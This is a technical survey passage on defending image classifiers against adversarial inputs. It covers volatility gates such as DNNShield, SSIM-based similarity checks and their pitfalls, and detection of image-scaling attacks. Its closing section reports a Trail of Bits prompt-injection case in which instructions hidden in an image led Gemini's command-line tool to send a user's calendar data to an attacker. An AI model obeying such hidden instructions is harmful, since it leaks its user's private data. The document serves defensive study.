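Any volatility gate needs its own threshold for each classifier and each kind of image, because both affect how much the output changes for normal inputs. Dang and Matsui used 0.1 for digits and 0.92 for photographs, although they present a fixed threshold as an advantage over feature squeezing, which needs a new one for each dataset.

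### Matching the disturbance to the classifier's confidence

An attacker can keep altering an image after the classifier gets it wrong, until the classifier is highly confident in the wrong class. A small disturbance no longer reveals such an image, and a large one that does also changes the classifier's output on many clean images. Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *DNNShield* by adding errors of a fixed size inside VGG16. Errors below 50% exposed very few attacks, while errors of 100% exposed most of them but also caused 80% of clean images to be rejected.

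DNNShield scales the disturbance to the classifier's confidence. It leaves the image alone and disturbs the classifier, by ignoring some of its weights at random. For each image it works as follows:

1. The full classifier runs once. Its confidence is the number of standard deviations by which the highest raw class score exceeds the average raw score.
2. The confidence sets a maximum share of weights to ignore, with a higher maximum for a more confident answer.
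3. In each of the network's filters, the system ignores a random share of the weights, from zero up to that maximum, starting with the smallest weights. It then runs the reduced classifier.
4. The system computes the L1 distance between the two outputs. It accepts the image if the distance is very low and refuses it if the distance is very high.
5. If the distance is in between, the system makes another random reduction, averages the distances so far, and applies a less demanding pair of limits. If it has not decided after four or eight such runs, it accepts the image.

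Ignoring the smallest weights first is essential. When Samavatian and colleagues instead ignored weights at random, regardless of size, the gate rejected more than 90% of clean images, because losing a few large weights can change the classifier's output completely.

DNNShield caught 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, two networks trained on ImageNet, with a false rejection rate of 6% on both. Feature squeezing, refitted to the same images, caught 55% on VGG16 with 6% false rejections and 79% on ResNet50 with 3%. The gap was widest for high-confidence attacks. For one such attack, DNNShield caught 93% of the images made for VGG16, while feature squeezing caught 4%.

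DNNShield has four thresholds, two for the first comparison and two for later ones. Samavatian and colleagues set them using the scores of both clean and attacked images, so the designer needs examples of attacks, which feature squeezing does not require. The choice of thresholds made little difference for ResNet50 but more for VGG16, whose scores were more spread out. DNNShield accepts undecided images, which reduces false rejections. A designer who considers wrong answers worse than refusals could reject those images instead, without changing anything else.

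### The smallest change that flips the label

A gate that tries a few disturbances may miss the one that would have changed the answer. The alternative is to consider every disturbance up to a given size. The robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x is the largest distance within which the label stays the same:

R(f, x) = max { η : f(y) = f(x) for every y with |y_i − x_i| ≤ η at every pixel i }

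For pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 means that changing any or all pixels by up to about 2.5 grey levels each cannot change the classifier's answer. A low radius is suspicious, so the gate rejects inputs below the threshold rather than above it.

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed these radii with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the label cannot change within a given distance. Repeatedly halving the search range finds the radius. A gate with a fixed threshold needs only one proof, that the radius is at least the threshold.

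An exact verifier settles the question either way but is slow. An approximate verifier is faster but sometimes fails to prove a true statement, so it gives a radius that is too small and may cause the gate to reject a stable input. On a small network where Liu and colleagues could compute both radii, the approximate radius was zero for some inputs and between 44% and 100% of the exact radius for the rest.

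The table shows their results for a small image network on MNIST, using approximate radii and 100 inputs of each kind.

| Threshold | Correctly classified inputs refused | Misclassified clean inputs refused | FGSM images refused (ε = 0.1) | CW images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.010, the gate also refused every image from HopSkipJump, an attack that needs the classifier's answers but not its weights. The column for misclassified clean inputs matters as much as the attack results because it shows that volatility can reveal ordinary mistakes as well as tampering. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers can therefore use the same check for both.

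The method did much worse on CIFAR-10. The average radius of correctly classified images was 0.0017, less than half a grey level. FGSM images had almost the same average, 0.0017 at a strength of 0.1, while CW images averaged 0.0003. The gate could therefore separate CW images from clean ones but not FGSM images. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the network's low accuracy, which was only 73.7% on test images.

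That may be part of the reason, but the MNIST radii also fit the idea that FGSM overshoots the boundary. On the network in the table, the radius of FGSM images averaged 0.0055 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.0032 at 0.05, so the larger step left them in more stable positions. Images from CW and HopSkipJump, which try to keep the change small, averaged 0.0021 and 0.0011. A volatility gate is therefore best at catching the attacks that are hardest to see, while a noise gate may more easily catch a cruder attack that adds more noise.

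### Genuine inputs near a class boundary

A legitimate image can also lie near a decision boundary. For example, a handwritten 4 with a nearly closed top looks like a 9, and a slight blur may close the gap. The classifier's output for such a digit changes under disturbance, as it does for an attacked image, because both lie near a boundary.

Converting scores into probabilities makes the effect stronger. With two classes, a network typically computes a raw score for each and converts the difference d into a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) for the leading class. Suppose a disturbance lowers d by 2. The table shows the result for a clear image and an ambiguous one.

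| Image | d before and after | Leading class before | Same class after | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 → 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 1 → −1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.92 |

The disturbance changes the raw scores of both images equally, but the ambiguous image's volatility score is about 30 times higher. The ambiguous image would still pass a threshold of 1.1402. A threshold of 0.0029 would reject both images, which shows how strongly the MNIST gate depends on a classifier whose predictions are almost always certain.

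Samavatian and colleagues use a result from randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, to explain why the disturbance should depend on confidence. If the two most probable classes have probabilities P₁ and P₂ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the answer is stable within a distance of:

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂))

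Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is 2.33σ for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but 0.25σ for 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities measure how often the classifier picks each class over many noisy copies of an input, not its confidence in a single run, so the formula motivates DNNShield's design but doesn't guarantee its results. In tests of DNNShield, clean images with low confidence became volatile under strong disturbance. DNNShield disturbs those images less to reduce false rejections.

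Some of these rejections are useful because a classifier is more likely to be wrong on ambiguous images, as the high rejection rate for misclassified digits suggests. But the gate also rejects ambiguous images that the classifier labels correctly, so false rejections are not spread evenly across legitimate inputs. If one class resembles another more than most do, its false rejection rate will be higher than the overall rate. A designer can check for this by computing the false rejection rate for each class and the classifier's accuracy on the rejected images.

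### The cost of extra runs

A volatility gate multiplies the computation for every input, including the great majority that nobody has altered. The table compares the gates described so far.

| Gate | Work for each input | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, three squeezers | 4 classifier runs | Over 4 times the unprotected running time |
| Low-pass comparison, two windows | 3 classifier runs | None reported |
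| DNNShield | 2 to 9 classifier runs | 1.5 to 2 times on special hardware, 15 to 25 times on a GPU |
| Approximate robustness check | 1 proof | 0.07 to 2.7 seconds on small networks |
| Exact robustness check | 1 proof | 11 seconds on a network of about 100 neurons |

The copies in feature squeezing are independent, so a GPU can process them together, and the delay may grow less than the computation. DNNShield has to finish the full run before it can choose a disturbance, but one reduced run is then enough for more than 80% of clean images, and fewer than 10% need more than two. Its high overhead on a GPU comes mainly from generating random numbers. Samavatian and colleagues avoided this with a modified accelerator chip design, which an operator who rents ordinary hardware cannot use.

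Exact robustness checks are too slow to keep up with a camera, and their running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Approximate checks scale better, but the verifiers available to Liu and colleagues in 2020 could not handle the layer types in the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks.

Repeating only the last part of the network's computation takes less processing. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, trained a network whose first part turns the image into a mean and a variance for each internal feature. The system uses these to draw 100 random sets of features, classifies each set with the short final part of the network, and takes a vote. It rejects the image if the winning class has too few votes. The 100 repeats add about 2% to the computation on a GPU.

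The threshold was chosen using the test images themselves, so that the gate refused no more than 10% of the clean images that the classifier got right. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose from 77.7% with no refusals to 89.6% on the images the gate accepted. Under the strongest of six attacks on each image, it rose from 51.0% to 56.2%. The gain under attack is modest, and the operator must train the classifier in this way.

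### Volatility across a batch

A different kind of score needs no extra runs, because it compares the inputs in a batch with each other. Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, published in November 2025, compute it from the classifier's ordinary outputs for N inputs. For each input, the margin δ is the highest class probability minus the second highest. They sort the margins from smallest to largest and compare each one with the next:

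v_k = ( log( δ_(k+1) / (δ_k + ε₀) ) )²

The tiny constant ε₀, for example 0.000001, prevents division by zero. The batch score, VC, is the average of v_k over the central 60% of the sorted list:

VC = (1 / 0.6N) · Σ from k = 0.2N to 0.8N of v_k

With natural logarithms, neighbouring margins of 0.90 and 0.91 add 0.00012 to the score, while neighbouring margins of 0.30 and 0.60 add 0.48, about 4,000 times as much. The score is therefore low when the sorted margins rise smoothly and high when they jump.

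Hemmati and colleagues tested three networks, two on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each network, they drew 25 sets of 1,000 clean test images and replaced between 0 and 100 images in a set with FGSM versions at a strength of 0.10. As the number of attacked images grew, accuracy fell and the logarithm of VC rose. Their correlation was about −0.94 for both MNIST networks and −0.89 for the CIFAR-10 network. Once 5% of the images were attacked, the difference from clean sets was significant under a t-test, which is used to check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

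In a second test, they attacked all 10,000 test images at strengths from 0 to 0.030. The correlations were −0.95 and −0.99 on MNIST and −0.85 on CIFAR-10. They also tracked the score on clean images while a network was training. The correlation was −0.88 when accuracy was above 50%, but only −0.13 when it was at or below 50%. The score is therefore least reliable as a warning of failure when the classifier is failing badly.

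The high correlations in the first test are weaker evidence than they appear, because accuracy and VC both depend on the number of attacked images. Any quantity that changes steadily with that number would correlate strongly with accuracy. The average margin is simpler and might do just as well, but the study does not compare the two. A significant t-test also does not show how often attacks would be detected, because two groups can have clearly different averages while many of their members overlap. The study gives no threshold, detection rate or false rejection rate for single batches.

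The trimming makes it harder to know what the score responds to. In a batch of 1,000, the average leaves out roughly the lowest 200 margins. If the attacked images have low margins, as many as 100 of them may be among those left out. They can then affect the score only by displacing clean images into the central part, which starts at the 11th percentile of the clean images instead of the 20th. Clean images with lower margins are probably more spread out, which would raise VC without any attacked image entering the calculation.

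VC also depends on batch size, because the sorted margins lie closer together in a larger batch. Doubling the number of inputs roughly halves the gaps and cuts VC to about a quarter, even if the inputs are of the same kind. An operator can therefore compare VC only between batches of equal size.

VC also does not measure how large the margins are. It depends on their ratios, so dividing every margin in a batch by ten hardly changes it. If every margin is 0.05, the classifier is unsure of every input, yet each v_k is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and VC is almost zero, which is as good a score as a batch can get. An attacker who filled a whole batch with equally confident adversarial examples would also get a low VC. The strongest CW images that Xu and colleagues made for MNIST had an average confidence of 99.99%, so a batch of them would have margins close to 1 and a VC close to zero. The only attack Hemmati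 and colleagues tested was FGSM, and they did not test corrupted inputs or a change in the mix of legitimate inputs.

VC's main limitation is that it does not identify which inputs are bad. Sorting discards their identity, and the score describes the whole list. If 50 images in a batch of 1,000 are attacked, an operator who refuses the batch also rejects 950 legitimate images. Accepting or refusing individual inputs requires one of the gates that rerun the classifier. VC is better suited to the early-warning role that Hemmati and colleagues propose, in which a sudden rise prompts someone to look at the inputs. Adding the average margin to the same display would take no extra effort and would reveal a batch in which the classifier has uniformly low confidence.

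## What the structural similarity index measures

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images of the same size and gives a score of at most 1, which only identical images reach. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, developed it to predict how people would rate a compressed or damaged picture when the original is available for comparison. A similarity gate instead uses it to reject an input if its SSIM with a reference image is too low.

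### The formula

The calculation takes the same small window from both images, x from one and y from the other. It needs each window's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the covariance σ_xy, which is positive if pixels that are bright in x tend to be bright in y. Three terms compare the windows:

brightness: l = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σ_x σ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

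structure: s = (σ_xy + C₃) / (σ_x σ_y + C₃)

The brightness term is 1 if the means are equal, and the contrast term is 1 if the standard deviations are equal. The structure term is close to an ordinary correlation coefficient, so it is near 1 for matching patterns, near 0 for unrelated ones and near −1 if one pattern is the negative of the other. SSIM is the product of the three. Wang and colleagues set C₃ to half of C₂, which merges contrast and structure into one fraction:

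SSIM(x, y) = l · (2σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is almost black or almost flat. They depend on the range L of possible pixel values, which is 255 for 8-bit images:

C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² = 6.5025

C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² = 58.5225

The window is 11 by 11 pixels, with weights that fall off from the centre along a bell curve. It moves across the images one pixel at a time, and the SSIM of the two images is the average of the values computed at each position.

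### Why researchers preferred it to squared error

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels in two images, so it ignores the pattern that the changes form. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210, or an RMS difference of about 14.5 grey levels. The altered images differ greatly in visible quality, and their SSIM scores reflect this. A uniform change in brightness scored 0.990 and stretched contrast 0.917, while scattered black and white pixels scored 0.775, blur 0.705 and JPEG compression 0.695.

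Wang and colleagues also collected people's ratings of 344 compressed photographs. SSIM predicted these ratings better than PSNR and two other measures on every criterion the study used. This is good evidence about how people judge compressed images, but it does not show how well SSIM predicts a classifier's mistakes.

SSIM is also closer to MSE than the boat pictures suggest. If two windows have the same mean, the formula rearranges to:

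1 − SSIM = MSE / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

The loss of similarity is therefore the squared error in the window divided by how much the pixels there vary. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes an earlier comparison by Dosselmann and Yang, who left out the constants and found that one measure accounted for 93% to 100% of the variation in the other.

### The same noise on three patches

Suppose independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels falls on three patches of a photograph. The noise averages zero, so the brightness term stays close to 1. It is unrelated to the picture, so the covariance stays at the patch's original variance v, while the variance of the noisy patch rises to v + 64. The expected score is approximately:

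SSIM ≈ (2v + 58.5) / (2v + 64 + 58.5)

| Patch | Variance v | Calculation | SSIM | Noise that would lower SSIM to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong texture, such as gravel | 2,500 | 5,058.5 / 5,122.5 | 0.99 | 23.7 levels |
| Moderate texture, such as cloth | 400 | 858.5 / 922.5 | 0.93 | 9.8 levels |
| Nearly flat, such as clear sky | 4 | 66.5 / 130.5 | 0.51 | 2.7 levels |

A single threshold therefore allows more noise in textured images than in smooth ones. A threshold of 0.90 accepts gravel with more than 20 levels of noise but rejects a clear sky with 3 levels, which is less noise than Anaya and Barbu measured in a phone's long exposures. With the 8-level noise, a picture would score about 0.89 if it were four-fifths gravel and one-fifth sky, and about 0.61 if the proportions were reversed.

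The score for the sky depends heavily on C₂; without it, the score would be 8 / 72, or 0.11. In *MB-SSIM*, Reznik (2026) describes C₂ as a threshold near 10% contrast at mid-grey, far above the faintest contrast that people can detect.

Wang and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the constants. Reznik found that the constants did matter in a variant of SSIM that splits the image into several bands of detail. Cutting the factors 0.01 and 0.03 to a third raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.831 to 0.857, and tripling them lowered it to 0.782. The test used only one dataset, so it doesn't establish better values for general use.

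### Changes that barely lower the score

Small adversarial changes leave SSIM high. An FGSM change of 2 grey levels is the same size as noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the FGSM pattern is unrelated to the picture, the gravel, cloth and sky patches would score about 0.999, 0.995 and 0.94. The score also stays high along strong edges, where the variance is large. *Understanding SSIM* shows this in images with errors spread evenly over the picture.

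Averaging can hide a large change in a small area. Altering a 32-by-32-pixel square in a 224-by-224 image affects fewer than 4% of the window positions, so even if all of those scored zero, the whole image would still score about 0.96. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar problem with plain backgrounds, which counted as much as the object, so even a poor reconstruction tended to score well. The paper addressed this by giving the background no weight.

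Bright areas can change considerably at little cost. By the formula, darkening a uniform white area from 255 to 200 still gives 0.97.

A colour change can leave SSIM almost unchanged because many programs convert both images to grey before computing it. Blue contributes only about 11% of the grey value, so raising blue by 50 levels everywhere shifts a mid-grey area by less than 6 levels and leaves SSIM at 0.999. *Understanding SSIM* gives examples of plainly different colours that score about 0.99 and advises against using SSIM on colour images.

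### Harmless changes that lower it sharply

A shift of a pixel or two can greatly lower SSIM without changing what the picture shows. For example, vertical stripes two pixels wide that alternate between 20 levels above and 20 below the average have a variance of 400. Shifting them sideways by one pixel makes the covariance between the original and shifted images zero, and SSIM falls to about 0.07. A shift of two pixels puts bright stripes where dark ones were, and SSIM falls to about −0.86. With coarser patterns, it takes a slightly larger shift to lower SSIM as much.

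*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues, which showed that SSIM and similar measures cannot handle rotations or translations. A low score therefore does not distinguish an attack that moves the picture's contents from a slight camera movement between two frames.

A variant called complex-wavelet SSIM compares wavelet coefficients instead of pixels and tolerates small shifts and rotations. This would help with an unsteady camera, but a gate that uses it would also miss some small shifts and rotations that an attacker introduces.

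SSIM exaggerates differences in dark areas. Changing a uniform area from 0 to 2 lowers the score to 0.62, although people can hardly see the difference. Changing it from 253 to 255 leaves the score above 0.999. Changing black to 26, still a very dark grey, gives a score of about 0.01. This matters for MNIST digits, which are mostly black background.

Fine regular patterns have a similar effect. *Understanding SSIM* compares two copies of a photograph. One has a checkerboard pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 6 levels, and the other has the same pattern inverted. The copies look alike unless the viewer zooms in, but many windows have negative scores. In a flat area, the formula gives about −0.10.

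### SSIM as a measure of how visible an attack is

In *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, Clements and Lao compared SSIM with ratings from 86 people, who scored adversarial images from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The images came from PGD and three variants designed to look more natural, here labelled A, B and C.

| Dataset | Attack | SSIM | RMS error (pixel range 0 to 1) | Average rating |
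|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.885 | 0.024 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | A | 0.936 | 0.017 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 0.948 | 0.015 | 2.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 0.980 | 0.014 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.958 | 0.072 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet | B | 0.961 | 0.069 | 1.67 |
| ImageNet | A | 0.969 | 0.061 | 1.94 |
| ImageNet | C | 0.975 | 0.055 | 1.58 |

Within each dataset, images with higher SSIM generally received better ratings. The exception was on ImageNet, where people preferred B to A despite B's lower SSIM. But RMS error ranks the attacks in the same order as SSIM, so these results give no reason to prefer SSIM to the simpler measure.

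The same SSIM also means different things on different datasets. CIFAR-10 images with an average SSIM of 0.980 received worse ratings than ImageNet images with an average of 0.958. Each dataset has only four averages, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support a single SSIM threshold above which an attack is invisible.

SSIM can still help identify images that an attack has ruined. Hameed and György show two altered versions of a handwritten 3 whose pixel values are almost equally far from the original's. The nearly unrecognisable version has an SSIM of 0.39, while the one that is easy to read has an SSIM of 0.58.

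They also found that an attacker can make adversarial images while keeping SSIM high. These images fooled an adversarially trained MNIST classifier in almost every case, while an ordinary PGD attack succeeded on 7% of images. A high SSIM with the original is therefore not evidence that the classifier will be right.

### Why a threshold cannot be copied between libraries

Programs that compute SSIM use different settings, and some of these differences are large enough to reverse a gate's decision. The table shows the formula's results for the same three patches and the same 8-level noise. The last row is based on the assumption that shrinking does not change the patches' variance.

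| Setting | Gravel | Cloth | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.510 |
| Data range L set to twice the true range | 0.988 | 0.942 | 0.791 |
| L = 255, but pixel values run from 0 to 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Factors 0.01 and 0.03 cut to a third | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.185 |
| Both images shrunk by a factor of four first | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.943 |

It is easy to set the wrong data range. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) reports that scikit-image, a common Python library, assumes that decimal pixel values run from −1 to 1 and sets L to 2. If the values run from 0 to 1, this doubles the range, which is the case shown in the table.

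Another library, torchmetrics, computes L from the highest and lowest values in the two images, so the constants change with the images. In a foggy scene whose values span only 100 levels, C₂ would be 9, and the sky patch would score 0.21 instead of 0.51.

Normalisation causes a related problem. Multiplying all pixel values by a constant does not affect SSIM if L is scaled by the same factor, but adding a constant changes the brightness term. Dohmen and colleagues warn that SSIM can become negative after a common normalisation that sets the average pixel value to zero. Designers should therefore compute SSIM before any such step in the classifier's preprocessing.

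*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 implementations at their default settings. Some shrink large images until the shorter side is about 256 pixels, as the reference method recommends, while others use the full size. Some use a bell-shaped window and others a square one with equal weights. On 3,000 distorted pictures, the correlation between their scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.667 to 0.802. The paper attributes the best results to shrinking. Shrinking also removes much of the noise that a gate might be meant to detect.

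Sources differ even on the default window size in scikit-image. Venkataramanan and colleagues list it as 11 by 11 pixels, while *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives it as 7. A designer should set the window size explicitly.

Window size matters because a small window reacts strongly to noise in a few pixels, while a large one can average away a local change. The effect also depends on image size. *Mask and Restore* (2023) used the same 11-by-11 window on images 32 and 224 pixels wide, and the loss of similarity tended to be greater on the larger images. *A Validation Framework for Quantum Simulation of Spin Dynamics* (2026), which applies SSIM to physics measurements, recommends checking whether results hold when the window size changes modestly, and says that no universal threshold exists.

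Colour handling also varies. Hameed and György averaged the scores of the red, green and blue channels, while Venkataramanan and colleagues mostly used brightness alone. A designer who changes any of these settings has to score the legitimate inputs again and choose a new threshold.

### Multi-scale SSIM and learned distances

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) compares contrast and structure at five sizes, halving the images each time, and compares brightness only at the smallest. It then raises the results to exponents that differ by size and multiplies them. MS-SSIM often agrees with people's ratings better than SSIM does, but not always. In Reznik's tests on one set of images, its correlation with the ratings was 0.833 at a viewing distance of 50 cm, against 0.778 for SSIM. At 100 cm, SSIM's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.833 against 0.820.

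MS-SSIM is less suitable for detecting fine adversarial noise because each halving of the image also halves independent noise. Noise of 8 levels at full size falls to 0.5 at the smallest size. MS-SSIM can also fail because a negative structure term raised to a fractional power has no real value. *Understanding SSIM* points out that many programs then return "not a number". Comparisons with that value normally count as false, so a gate that refuses scores below a threshold would accept the image unless its designer handles this case separately.

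Learned distances compare the internal features that a trained neural network computes from each image. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which uses an image-classification network. Dohmen and colleagues report that LPIPS matches human judgements of natural images better than many other measures. A related measure, DISTS, gives more weight to texture and is less affected by small misalignments.

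Learned distances capture differences that SSIM handles badly, but they require running another network on both images. That network can have its own adversarial examples, so a small learned distance does not guarantee that the input is unaltered either.

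## Choosing what to compare the input with

SSIM compares two images, but a gate receives only one. The clean original would be the ideal reference, but an operator who had it would classify it instead of the input. The designer therefore has to make or find a substitute, and what a low score means depends on the substitute. A low score against a smoothed copy of the input is a sign of fine detail, while a low score against the previous video frame may only mean that something in the scene moved.

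### Images that change when they shrink

The similarity gate tested most thoroughly in published work guards against image-scaling attacks. Many classifiers accept only one small image size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the system first shrinks each photograph. An image-scaling attack uses an image that shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking. Xiao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019.

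In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) trace the weakness to scaling algorithms that ignore most of the pixels. Suppose a photograph of a sheep is 1,120 pixels wide and high, five times the width and height that the classifier takes. When they shrink it by this much, two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, effectively keep only one pixel from each five-by-five block. An attacker can replace the kept pixels, 4% of the total, with those of a small picture of a wolf. People looking at the full-size photograph still see a sheep, but the classifier receives the picture of the wolf.

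When the scaling algorithm averages several pixels, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that still works:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

S is the original photograph, T is the picture the attacker wants the classifier to receive, and ε is a small tolerance. The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but only a few of each are common. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights, because the classifier receives a picture of a wolf and correctly labels it as a wolf.

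For the same reason, the model's answer is likely to stay stable and confident when a volatility gate disturbs the shrunken image. A noise gate may miss the attack too. If one pixel in 25 is changed, only 16% of two-by-two blocks contain a changed pixel, which raises the median wavelet estimate by at most about a quarter. An estimate of 3 grey levels would become 3.7, an increase well within the differences between ordinary cameras.

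### Decamouflage

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) screens full-size images with three checks. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it to its original size, and compares the result with the input. This slightly blurs an ordinary photograph, but it turns an attack image into the hidden picture, which has little in common with the input.

The SSIM formula shows how large the difference can be. If a patch with a variance of 400 loses a fifth of that variance as fine detail, the score is (640 + 58.5) / (720 + 58.5), or 0.90. If the output is instead an unrelated patch with the same mean and variance, the covariance is zero and the score is 58.5 / 858.5, or 0.07.

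The second check replaces each pixel with the darkest one in a small window and compares the result with the input. If the input is a bright image of a sheep with dark wolf pixels scattered through it, this filter spreads the wolf pixels over their neighbours. Kim and colleagues also tried median and maximum filters, but the minimum filter revealed the hidden picture best. The minimum filter also darkens ordinary photographs, which lowers their scores. Benign images had an average SSIM of 0.74 with their filtered copies, compared with 0.91 with their rescaled copies.

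The third check needs no reference image. The attacker's pixels lie at regular intervals, which produces bright peaks in the Fourier spectrum. The check counts the peaks near the centre and flags the image if there are two or more. The gate rejects an image if at least two of the three checks flag it.

Kim and colleagues set the thresholds using 1,000 benign and 1,000 attack images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, then tested those thresholds on 1,000 images of each kind from another collection, Caltech 256. They also set thresholds from the benign images alone, at the most suspicious 1% of scores, which for SSIM is the lowest 1%.

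| Check | Threshold set with attack images | False rejections | False acceptances | False rejections, 1% cut | False acceptances, 1% cut | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, MSE | 1,715 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11 ms |
| Rescaling, SSIM | 0.61 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 137 ms |
| Minimum filter, MSE | 5,683 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 11 ms |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 0.38 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 174 ms |
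| Peak count | 2 peaks | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3 ms |
| Majority vote | – | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | – |

The peak count uses the same fixed threshold in both settings. The times are for an ordinary desktop PC.

For rescaling, SSIM did no better than MSE and took 12 times as long. Kim and colleagues expect SSIM to work better on badly distorted images, but they did not test this. They also rejected PSNR, saying that its values for benign and attack images overlapped. This is puzzling because PSNR is MSE on another scale. An MSE of 1,715 equals a PSNR of about 15.8 dB, so exactly the same images would be rejected with either threshold.

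There is some reason to doubt the false rejection rates for the 1% cut. All twelve false rejection rates, from cuts at 1%, 2% and 3% with two measures and two checks, matched their cuts to the first decimal place. On 1,000 new photographs, the measured rate would typically differ from a true rate of 1% by about 0.3 points through chance alone, and a different collection could increase the difference. The rates may therefore have been measured on the same benign images used to set the thresholds. The false acceptance rates do not have this problem.

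Among the images used for development, 99.3% of the originals had one peak and 98.2% of the attack images had more than one, which implies 0.7% false rejections and 1.8% false acceptances. In the test results, the false rejection rate is higher than the false acceptance rate, so either the two collections differ or the paper has swapped the two rates.

Anyone who copies the method also has to correct the printed algorithm, which flags an image if its score is at or above the threshold, for both MSE and SSIM. This works for MSE, where a high score means a large difference, but the comparison must be reversed for SSIM, where a high score means high similarity. With an SSIM threshold of 0.61, the printed rule would reject the average benign image, which scores 0.91, and accept the attacks. The accompanying text has the opposite error. It accepts images with high scores for both metrics, which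 is wrong for MSE.

Kim and colleagues argue that the few attacks their gate accepted were mostly harmless. They gave some of these images to commercial vision services from Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which did not recognise the attacker's target in most of them. But the services often failed to recognise the original subject too, so the operator would still get a wrong answer. Microsoft's service, for example, described one altered photograph of a fish as a blue background.

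### Later checks for scaling attacks

Re-enlarging the image is an older idea than Decamouflage. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) describes two earlier proposals that compare the input with a shrunken and re-enlarged copy, one using histograms of the pixel values and the other using a measure called colour scattering. Kim and colleagues found that histograms did not separate attacks from ordinary images.

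Quiring and colleagues retested the peak count in 2023 and found it ineffective, because ordinary photographs can also have several peaks. It still performed worse than their own checks when they chose the threshold from data instead of fixing it at two.

Those checks use the image sizes before and after shrinking, which the operator knows but Decamouflage does not use. These sizes determine the positions of an attack's peaks, which must lie at multiples of the output size from the centre of the spectrum. For the sheep photograph, these are 224 and 448 steps away in each direction, which gives 24 positions besides the centre. One check averages the spectrum around these positions and ranks the result against the whole spectrum. Another finds the strongest peak in the region around each position and averages the distances between the actual and expected positions. A photograph of a fence may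 have strong peaks, but they are unlikely to fall at all the expected positions.

When the attack replaced the whole picture, the new frequency checks detected every attack, and checks that compare pixels detected at least 99%. Attacks on a small area are harder to detect. For example, an attacker might plant a small black square in training images that appears only after the images are shrunk, so that the classifier learns to respond to it. Earlier methods failed on such attacks, which is unsurprising because they average their scores over the whole image. The frequency checks detected 90% of these attacks, and the pixel checks detected at least 75%.

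Frequency checks did better than pixel comparisons only when the attacker didn't know about the checks. Pixel comparisons withstood an attacker who did know, while frequency checks didn't, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both. This result also supports the rescaling idea behind Decamouflage, but not its peak count.

An operator who controls the shrinking step has a simpler remedy in area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight, so an attacker has no ignored pixels to exploit. Kim and colleagues object that this may cause compatibility problems and can leave faint traces of the hidden picture. Area scaling is also slower and does not detect attempted attacks. Detection is therefore most useful to an operator who wants to trace attackers, screen a collection of images, or protect a product whose scaling step they cannot change.

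### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

Attackers can also hide written instructions in an image so that they become legible only after an AI assistant's software shrinks it. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini command-line tool. The tool then sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address, because its settings automatically approved actions in a connected service. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports similar attacks on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, among others.

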